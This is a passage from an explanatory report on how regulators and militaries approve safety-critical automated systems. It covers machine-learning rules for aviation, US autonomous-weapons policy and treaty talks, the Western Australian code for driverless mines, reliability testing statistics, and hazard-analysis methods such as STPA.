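EASA is doing this work partly because the EU's AI Act requires aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk AI. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved postponing those requirements until August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by certain EU laws, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). That date does not apply directly to aviation, which has its own arrangement under the Act, but the delay probably reduces the pressure on EASA to finish quickly.

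Manufacturers can already apply for approval of a particular system, and EASA then sets special conditions for that project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept machine learning only in components below software levels A and B, and only if training has finished before the system enters service.

### The joint standard and the FAA

Regulations usually set what a manufacturer must achieve, and an industry standard describes an acceptable way to achieve it. A joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, created in 2019, is writing the standard for machine learning. Both manufacturers and regulators take part. The committee published a list of concerns about existing methods in April 2021 and then began work on the standard, which is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It should cover aircraft and ground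 systems.

The committee is behind schedule in publishing the standard. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

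The first version will cover only software levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on what to require at A and B. Machine learning could therefore help with functions whose failure would be major at worst. This is a sensible start, but the limit works only if severity is rated correctly. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation "major" in normal flight, so a machine-learned version of MCAS could have qualified under that rating.

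The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general rules. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, it distinguishes "learned" systems, which do not change after approval, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA plans to begin with learned systems in less critical roles. It also warns against treating AI as a person, and keeps accountability with the designers and developers.

One early project was a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising height. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional calculation that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is rated level D, meaning that its mistakes would have only minor effects. Collins described the network, its training data, its test results and the conditions in which it would work, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough in a document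 called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle machine learning. The project does prove this for a simple, low-risk adviser, but it is much weaker evidence that the procedures can handle a system that steers the aircraft.

The FAA also thinks the joint standard concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants measurements of the network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The concern is reasonable, since a careful team can still train a bad network. But the measurements depend on the test data, so the FAA will need evidence about how developers chose that data. As of late 2026 the FAA does not appear to have issued general certification rules for machine learning, and a manufacturer that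 wants approval in both the United States and Europe may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

### How SMART got approval

SMART, the FAA's new planning tool, did not need a type certificate, because it is ground software that the agency buys and uses itself. The FAA chose it through a competition between three companies, according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator*, and awarded the contract in June 2026. Limited use began about three months later. Werner (2026) reports in *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues* that an adviser to the FAA had said the industry found the timetable too fast.

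SMART changes the air traffic system, so it should have gone through the Air Traffic Organization's own safety process. The FAA does not appear to have published an assessment or said which software level, if any, it applied. It limited the launch and has staff review the tool's recommendations. It has also said that it will add functions as it continues to test the tool and train people, FedScoop reported. These are sensible precautions for a tool that advises planners, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone assessed the risk that a wrong forecast would overload a controller.

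CAPA reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, has cited a "96% confidence level" for the airspace models. If that means the forecasts are right 96% of the time, one in 25 is wrong. That could be good enough for predicting delays, depending on what the models were forecasting and how far ahead, but it can't be compared with a permitted failure rate per flight hour.

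## How are automated weapons and mine trucks approved?

The US military approves its own automated weapons. Mining companies largely judge the risks of their own driverless trucks, although Western Australia has expected them to submit their plans to a state regulator. Neither sector has a close equivalent of the certificate that an airliner needs to carry passengers. About 100 countries want binding international rules on autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 they failed to start formal treaty negotiations.

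### Rating a weapon's risks

The US military grades hazards with a standard called MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list the ways a system could cause unintended harm and grade each one for severity and probability. Any death counts as catastrophic, and so does damage of $10 million or more. Probability refers to the whole life of an item, such as one launcher, so "occasional" means that the harm is likely to happen at some point in that life. The two grades together give the level of risk:

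| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent or probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers should remove a hazard or design around it if they can, and rely on warnings and training only when they can't. Someone must then accept the remaining risk before troops use the system. The manager of the weapon programme can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk goes to an executive who oversees several programmes, and a high risk goes to the head of acquisition for the Army, Navy or Air Force. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also agree to serious and high risks.

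Suppose a battery's software might label a friendly jet as a missile. The severity is catastrophic because the error could kill the pilot. If engineers think the error is likely at some point in the battery's life, the risk is high. If they call it "remote", the risk is serious. If they call it "improbable", the risk is only medium, and the programme manager can accept it without asking anyone more senior. The probability grade therefore determines who has to review the hazard, and the programme's own engineers usually propose that grade. Similarly, MCAS received less scrutiny because Boeing rated it "major".

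As in aviation, the standard sets no permitted failure rate for software, and instead ranks it by how much control it has. If a mistake could kill someone, software that can act without anyone being able to intervene needs the most thorough scrutiny, including analysis of its code. The code analysis isn't required if a person must complete the software's commands and there are independent safeguards. That is reasonable if the person checks each command before completing it, but people often approve a machine's bad advice.

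### Is the weapon lawful?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its own rules require similar reviews.

Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a particular military target or limit its effects. Whether an automated weapon is indiscriminate depends on test results and on where troops will use it. A munition that searches for tanks but sometimes mistakes buses for them might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a city. The lawyers may therefore approve it only for certain places or targets.

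Governments don't have to publish these reviews, and no international body checks them. The reviews are also narrower than safety assessments. The law of war protects civilians and others who are not fighting, but it doesn't generally forbid an army from shooting down its own jets by mistake. A careful review could therefore have found Patriot lawful without dealing with the fault that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003.

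### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

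Fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous if troops follow procedures to make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The missile that hit the F/A-18 in 2003 shows the weakness of this definition, because its seeker found an aircraft that nobody had chosen.

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the US government deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible, so the level can vary between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

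A flexible standard makes sense for a ship that has only seconds to stop a missile. But the standard is hard to fail, because a designer can argue that almost any amount of human judgement is appropriate in some situation. It is looser than the standard of meaningful human control, which requires a machine to respond to human reasons.

Some of the directive's other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The Patriot battery that fired when an officer ordered its launchers to "ready" would probably not have met that requirement.

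The directive's definition of failure includes human error, confusing controls and unexpected situations as well as broken parts, so a manufacturer can't dismiss an accident by saying that the system performed as designed. However, developers only have to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and the directive gives no figure for these.

### Who needs a senior review?

Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

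At the first review, the officials examine the design, a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. By the second, developers must have shown that operators can exercise enough judgement and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. Somebody must also be monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Such monitoring would have been useful at Dhahran, where officials didn't know how long the Patriot batteries were running.

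Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are too sudden or numerous for people to handle
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

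The second and third exemptions cover only weapons that fire at equipment, such as missiles and aircraft, not at people. Patriot's automatic mode and the automatic guns on warships appear to fall under the second. Most accidents with automated air defences have therefore involved weapons of a kind that needs no senior review. The exemption has a practical basis, since the military has used these weapons for decades and they protect people from fast attacks. But a defensive purpose doesn't make misidentification less likely, and an exempt battery can still kill a friendly pilot. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and commanders can't use them in other ways without approval.

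The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons and pointed out that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy.

### Pressure to approve weapons faster

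On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered an annual review (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest the public can read. The department must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

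In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse how changes might endanger American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Both are fair questions given the record of Patriot and the *Gettysburg*, and the missed deadline may mean that officials needed more time.

The military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the unpublished document describes future systems in which AI would start actions while people monitor them. This would be a move from management by consent towards management by exception. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply is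 compatible with the doctrine if the official meant only today's systems.

Suppliers can try to set limits. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures against the company. A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for public rules because the military can buy from another supplier.

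On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes several changes:

- Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.
- If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues.
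- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

The department issued a corrected copy by 10 November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

Drones can kill people while an official waits for a signature, so delay is a risk. But the memo makes refusing harder than approving, which gives a doubtful official a reason to approve. The armed services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This saves work when two bases use a weapon in the same way, but it is hard to recognise when they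 don't. Before Dhahran, few people would have thought that leaving a Patriot battery on for longer was a material change.

### Is new law needed?

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Campaigners wanted the treaty's November 2026 conference to start a year of negotiations on a new protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The groups worry about indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability. They want rules in place before armies depend on these weapons.

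Britain holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a training tool made with the UK defence laboratory Dstl, quotes the government's submission to the UN, which calls the law of armed conflict "technologically-agnostic". The tool supports this view with the philosopher Deane Baker's comparison between autonomous weapons and dogs. A dog's handler has to answer for the harm it does, even if the attack was unexpected. Someone who lends out a dog without mentioning that it hates postmen shares the responsibility.

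The comparison works well for an officer who uses a weapon without learning its limits, but less well when dozens of engineers and officials each know a little about the weapon and nobody knows about a dangerous flaw. Britain is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and that law requires people to take precautions to protect civilians, whatever weapon they use. But it may not be specific enough, because it doesn't say how reliable an autonomous weapon must be or how long it may search for targets.

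Another US objection to a ban, made in a 2018 paper, is that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and harm fewer civilians. Whether it does depends on the weapon, and a treaty could allow weapons that pass a strict test. Such a treaty would be difficult to enforce, however, because the same Patriot battery can wait for approval or fire automatically, and an inspector can't tell from the outside which mode its crew will choose in a war.

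A treaty might also do little about the accidents in air defence. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for example, would not cover most anti-missile systems.

The November talks ended early on Saturday the 21st. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The countries agreed to more talks aimed at shaping rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, called the agreement an important achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law found it disappointing but thought it could have been much worse.

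The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Some observers therefore suggest negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this and got treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined either one. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way might likewise bind mainly the countries least likely to use such weapons.

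At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment, affirming that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover conventional air defences such as Patriot.

### Western Australia's code for driverless mines

Western Australia's main guidance on driverless mining is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). Mine operators and equipment manufacturers helped the department write it. Because it is a code of practice, a company can use another method that is at least as safe, but a court can treat the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard.

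The code's central safety outcome is that an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a crewed one could reasonably be, even if the trucks lose contact with the control system. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't require a mine to show separately that pickup drivers and maintenance workers are as safe as before. A mine could meet it by protecting truck drivers while increasing the danger to others.

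The code divides the work between the companies that build the system and the mine that operates it. Builders should set performance specifications and tell the mine which risks remain. The mine should assess its own site, train its staff and check that any equipment it supplies, such as radios and servers, meets the builder's requirements. The mine submits a project management plan to the regulator, and an existing mine should submit an addendum before it introduces driverless machines. The plan includes a detailed risk assessment and describes how the system fails safely.

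The code is also meant to set out the role of the "competent person", although its glossary doesn't define the term. A mine should give commissioning tasks to people with the right knowledge and skills, and must document that it has assessed its workers' competence. A competent haul truck driver may not be competent to decide whether a stopped driverless truck is safe to board, so the mine has to assess people for each task.

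A mine should approve any change to the system's design or settings before anyone makes it, test the system afterwards and keep a log. It must also retrain and reassess the people affected. These rules cover maps and working practices as well as software. If a mine moves a junction, for example, someone should confirm that the digital map matches the road before trucks use it.

The state does not appear to have replaced the code. WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* page, last updated in February 2025, still offers it without any notice of a replacement. But the code refers to a 1994 mining safety law whose duties moved to the *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* in 2022, so its legal references are out of date even where its technical advice is still good.

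WorkSafe WA also has a separate code for mine traffic, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (web page updated 4 August 2026), which covers traffic management plans, the design and upkeep of haul roads, and the choice and maintenance of vehicles. The regulator's summary doesn't mention driverless trucks, but the code is relevant to them because an unmarked junction contributed to the 2014 collision at Jimblebar and wet roads caused many of the later incidents. The two codes complement each other, since better control software can't make up for a road layout that confuses drivers.

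### Rating a truck's ability to stop

ISO 17757, an international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, covers the system in more detail, including positioning, digital maps, obstacle detection, communications, braking and remote stopping. The International Organization for Standardization was still developing the standard when the 2015 code came out. It published the standard in 2017 and revised it in 2019. Separate standards on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, largely determine how dependable each safety function must be.

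ISO 13849, one of the functional safety standards that the 2015 code lists, rates safety functions from "a" to "e". Earth-moving machines now have a more specialised standard, ISO 19014, but the older one illustrates the method more simply. For a hazard that could cause serious injury or death, the required rating depends on how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm:

| Exposure | Can people usually avoid the harm? | Required rating | Dangerous failures per million hours |
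|---|---|---|---|
| Rare or brief | Yes | c | Fewer than 3 |
| Rare or brief | No | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Frequent or long | Yes | d | Fewer than 1 |
| Frequent or long | No | e | Fewer than 0.1 |

Suppose that a driverless truck must stop for a pickup that has broken down around a bend. A collision could kill the driver, who is rarely in this position but would have little chance to get away. The function therefore needs a "d" rating. Say that the sensor fails dangerously 0.4 times per million hours, the computer 0.1 times and the brake controls 0.2 times. The function needs all three, so the rates add up:

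0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7 dangerous failures per million hours

This is within the limit for "d", although the designers must also meet requirements for things such as self-testing and software. At a junction that pickups cross every few minutes, exposure would be frequent, so the same function would need an "e", and this figure is seven times the limit for that rating.

The rating mostly concerns faults, and a truck can also fail to stop when nothing is faulty. Suppose that a fleet has to stop for unexpected obstacles 300 times a year, and that daily checks find any failed part after an average of 12 hours. Failed parts would cause about

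300 × 12 × 0.7/1,000,000 ≈ 0.0025 missed stops a year

If working sensors overlook one obstacle in 1,000, perhaps because of dust, they would cause 0.3 missed stops a year, about 120 times as many. A mine that relied on the "d" rating alone would miss most of the risk. The rating also doesn't cover a truck whose brakes work but which can't stop in time because the road is too wet.

### How the two systems compare

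| | US weapons | Driverless mines under the 2015 code |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The weapon programme, military testers and lawyers, plus senior officials if the weapon isn't exempt | The mine and the system's builders; the regulator receives the plan |
| Independence | Testers can be separate from the programme, but everyone answers to the same department | The regulator is separate from the mine; an outside audit is optional |
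| What is published | The directive, but generally not the reviews of particular weapons | The code and some incident reports, but generally not a mine's full risk assessment |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The programme manager or someone more senior, depending on the risk level | The mine, using information from the builders |
| What reopens an approval | A substantial change to a reviewed weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures | A substantial change in operating conditions; the mine handles smaller changes itself |

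Mine trucks have a more independent overseer than weapons do, because the mining regulator is separate from the companies that run the trucks, though it isn't fully disinterested, since the state collects royalties from mining. The Pentagon's operational test office is separate from the programmes it tests, but it belongs to the same department, and Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. Secrecy about weapons is often justified, since an enemy could exploit a published weakness. Congress can see more than the public and has required annual reports on autonomous weapons until 2029. Mines have less reason for secrecy, and a company that published its risk assessment could help other mines avoid the same mistakes.

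The military is clearer about who accepts a risk because a named official has to do it, though that official is rarely the person in danger. Troops have a representative in the decision, but an airline passenger flying near a warship does not. At a mine, the company accepts the risk for everyone on the site. It should consult its workers, but they have no veto under the code.

The rules on reopening an approval work best for deliberate changes. A new targeting algorithm or a larger fleet of trucks should prompt a review, but gradual changes in how people use a system can escape notice. The directive therefore requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review. Under the code, mines should review their systems periodically, but they largely decide how often.

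## Can testing and hazard analysis show that a system is safe?

Testing can show that dangerous failures are fairly rare, but not that they are as rare as aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Hazard analysis can find dangers that tests miss, though it can't prove that it has found them all.

### How long a test would take

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below

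3 ÷ T

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. This would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 340 years with a thousand units running at once.

Showing safety through operating hours is more realistic for mine trucks. A fleet of 1,000 driverless trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would run for six million hours a year. To show that the trucks cause fewer than one death per ten million hours, the fleet would need to run for 30 million hours without a death, which would take five years. If one person died, it would need about 47 million hours, or nearly eight years.

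*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% probability of being safe. A safe system can also fail the test. A fleet that causes one death per 20 million hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of going five years without a death.

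Programs usually become more reliable as engineers remove bugs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined whether engineers could extrapolate this trend instead of testing the final version for millennia. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli used this trend to estimate what it would take for a flight control program to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues and that no repair introduces a new fault.

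Testing is more practical for systems that make few decisions. By the same researchers' calculations, a system that makes one decision a day could meet the target after about 16 months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls don't have this advantage because they make ten or more decisions a second.

Faster computers now allow far more simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that people then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. Simulation can also leave out physical problems. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) a robot for collecting space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, but experiments with real hardware exposed gaps.

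### When past hours stop counting

The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, that nobody changes the software, and that each hour is an independent test, none of which is true of real systems.

The Patriot clock error shows why independence matters. If testers restarted the computer every eight hours, they could run it for a million hours without losing a Scud, but they would only be repeating the first eight hours 125,000 times. The formula would give a limit of three failures per million hours, even though a battery left on for more than 20 hours would lose its target. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independence can make estimates extremely optimistic, because some unreliable software is very likely to pass a long test.

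Strictly, the count of hours should restart at zero after every software update. If the 1,000 trucks received an update every six months, they would run each version for a total of three million hours. Even if no one died, the lowest limit that could be set on any version's death rate would be one per million hours, ten times the target.

When a system's operating conditions change only a little, discarding its earlier record seems wasteful, but counting all of it is risky. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose counting part of the record for a self-driving vehicle that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure as about 120 summer ones.

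That method would help a mine whose trucks move from a wet site to a dry one, because there is good reason to think the new site is no worse. It would help much less with a move from a dry site to a wet one, and it doesn't yet cover software updates.

The records also have to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. A mine truck that stops for a tumbleweed loses a little time, but one that doesn't stop for a pickup can kill someone. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs which combine the two can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

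### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics combines this prior knowledge with the test results. But it normally requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and they rarely have grounds for so much detail.

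In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident the trucks cause at most one death per billion hours. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that statement. Here, it assigns the remaining 10% probability to a rate just over one death per ten million hours, which exceeds the limit but is hard to detect.

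The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the trucks are safe enough and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Trucks of the safer kind have a 99% chance of causing no deaths in 7.5 million hours, while trucks just over the limit have a 47% chance. The ratio is about 2.1, so 7.5 million hours without a death is enough.

| Confidence before the test | Hours needed without a death | Time for 1,000 trucks |
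|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 million | 5 years |
| 80% | 16 million | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 15 months |
| 95% | None | None |

The same method greatly reduces the test mileage needed for cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that, by the ordinary calculation, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that driver needs only 69 million.

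In the last row of the table, someone who is confident enough beforehand needs no test at all. This is the weakness of the approach, because the result depends on whether that confidence was justified. Boeing's engineers had analysed MCAS and thought pilots could deal with its failures. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that expensive analyses of this kind are "so often wrong", and does not attribute this to dishonesty.

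Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that an assumption that is conservative, or pessimistic, for one claim may not be for another. An assessor who uses an assumption to calculate a cautious limit on the death rate can't simply reuse it to predict next year's accidents.

Some safety engineers therefore reject probabilities for software faults. They think the figures waste effort and encourage self-deception, and would rather improve development practices. Littlewood and Strigini, who had published an influential article on the limits of testing in 1993, reply that nobody can tell which practices work best without asking how often the resulting systems fail. They also reject the argument that good practice alone should be enough for approval because nobody can prove a one-in-a-billion failure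 rate. If nobody can show that a system meets its target, they argue, regulators should admit that they are approving it with limited confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini have the better argument, provided people publish the assumptions with the number. According to Bishop and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator already asks for two kinds of evidence, one on the quality of the development work and another that includes independent statistical testing. Providing this evidence is easier for a nuclear plant, which usually has several separate layers of protection, so no single layer has to be extraordinarily reliable.

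Bishop and colleagues also suggest asking a narrower question, such as how likely a fleet is to get through the next year without an accident. A company could start with a few vehicles and add more as safe hours accumulate. The researchers consider a heavy truck in an open-pit mine one of the easier cases, because its task is limited and its surroundings are controlled.

However, when a fleet is growing fast, its safety record may cover fewer hours than the fleet is about to work. The number of driverless mine trucks in China rose almost sevenfold in two years. If that growth continued, the trucks would work more hours in the next year than in all previous years combined. People working near them would bear the risk while the company collected evidence about safety.

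### Two ways to look for hazards

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) starts with the parts of a system. Analysts list how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next, then grade how severe and how likely the result is. For a mine's radio trailer, they might write that a power fault would cut the network and stop the trucks. That outcome looks safe, with only production lost.

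System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts with the commands that people and machines give. It looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, even if every part works. A small analysis of a truck that restarts when communications return could go like this:

1. **Define the harm.** The truck crushes someone on foot. The hazard is a truck that moves while someone is beside it or climbing aboard.
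2. **Draw the chain of control.** The control room directs the software, the software commands the truck, and a worker nearby can stop it. The truck reports its position and mode, but nothing tells the software that someone is on foot.
3. **Look for unsafe versions of the command to drive on.** The table below lists them.
4. **Ask why each could happen.** Staff may think the truck has lost contact and can't move, or someone may clear the obstruction without knowing that a colleague is about to board.

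| Command to drive on | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Not given | The truck blocks the road, and workers have to approach it on foot |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The truck moves while someone is boarding, or the wrong truck moves |
| Given too early | The truck moves before its obstacle detection is fully working |
| Given too late | Someone walks into the area after a colleague has checked it |
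| Left in force too long | The truck returns to an old task after the road has changed |

The analysis leads to two rules. After a network failure, no truck should move until someone has confirmed that the area is clear. Anyone who approaches a truck should first lock it in a way that only they can release. These rules would have protected the two operators who were about to board in 2019, when only the radio trailer had broken.

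Even a machine's safety response needs hazard analysis. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for underground mines that retraces its route and lands if it loses its signal. On the way back, it could hit equipment or, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely the hazards it identifies are, and it misses people the analysts leave off the diagram. It also depends on someone knowing what the system ought to do. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a "semantic gap" between what people want from an autonomous system and what they manage to specify. The gap widens when the surroundings are unpredictable and the machine takes over judgements that people used to make without written rules. With machine learning, engineers don't have to write some of those rules, but they then have to show that the machine learned what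 they meant.

### Four methods in three mining workshops

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues asked people from the industry to try both methods and two others. One was HAZID, a guided brainstorm about what could go wrong. The other was Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), which covers the ways people might really behave, such as guessing, copying others or following the procedure.

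They held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine industry participants. One covered driverless trucks and another a remotely controlled coal processing plant. The third covered automated longwall mining, in which a machine cuts coal along a wide underground face while moving supports hold up the roof. Participants in the longwall workshop worried about getting crushed by a moving support and about not knowing whether the equipment was in automatic mode.

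The truck workshop shows how the methods differed:

| Method | Examples of what it found | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | A truck moves as someone approaches; after a halt, it usually travels some distance before it detects obstacles again | A systematic way to find hazards that nobody remembers |
| FMECA | Staff restart the wrong truck; a bank of earth is missing from the map | For a bad restart, it listed lost production and hitting an obstacle, but not hitting a person |
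| SAfER | A worker guesses where a vehicle's safety bubble ends, or assumes trucks will follow old wheel tracks | Three of its seven types of strategy, because time ran out |
| STPA | A worker presses "pause" and nothing happens, or pauses the wrong truck, and then walks up to it | Most commands; it covered only two for the trucks, and gave no remedy for a failed pause |

Participants using HAZID, the simplest method, identified the danger of a truck moving off as someone approaches. They may have known of real cases, since some of them said the method depends on knowledge of past events. Relying on such knowledge helps at an established mine but is a weakness when the machine is of a new kind.

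Participants rated SAfER the most effective, with 3.96 out of 5, followed by STPA (3.83), HAZID (3.78) and FMECA (3.70). These differences are too small to show which method is most effective. The researchers have no post-workshop survey from the truck group, so the ratings appear to come from the other two groups, which had a total of 17 industry participants. If four or five of them had rated SAfER one point lower, its average would have been about the same as FMECA's. HAZID was the easiest to learn and STPA the hardest.

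Each method got only about 75 minutes, and STPA always came last, when people were tired but had already discussed the system three times. The researchers also had no complete list of the real hazards, so they couldn't measure what share each method found. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough. They suggested starting with STPA's diagram, then using HAZID for existing systems or a mixture of STPA and FMECA for new ones, and finally adding SAfER to examine people's behaviour. This combination is sensible, but they haven't tested it yet.

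Maules Creek Coal funded the study and had no obvious stake in which method did best. It paid $255,500 under an enforceable undertaking, a binding promise to the New South Wales mining regulator, according to the University of Queensland's *Mining Automation Human Systems Integration*.

### What an enemy does to test results

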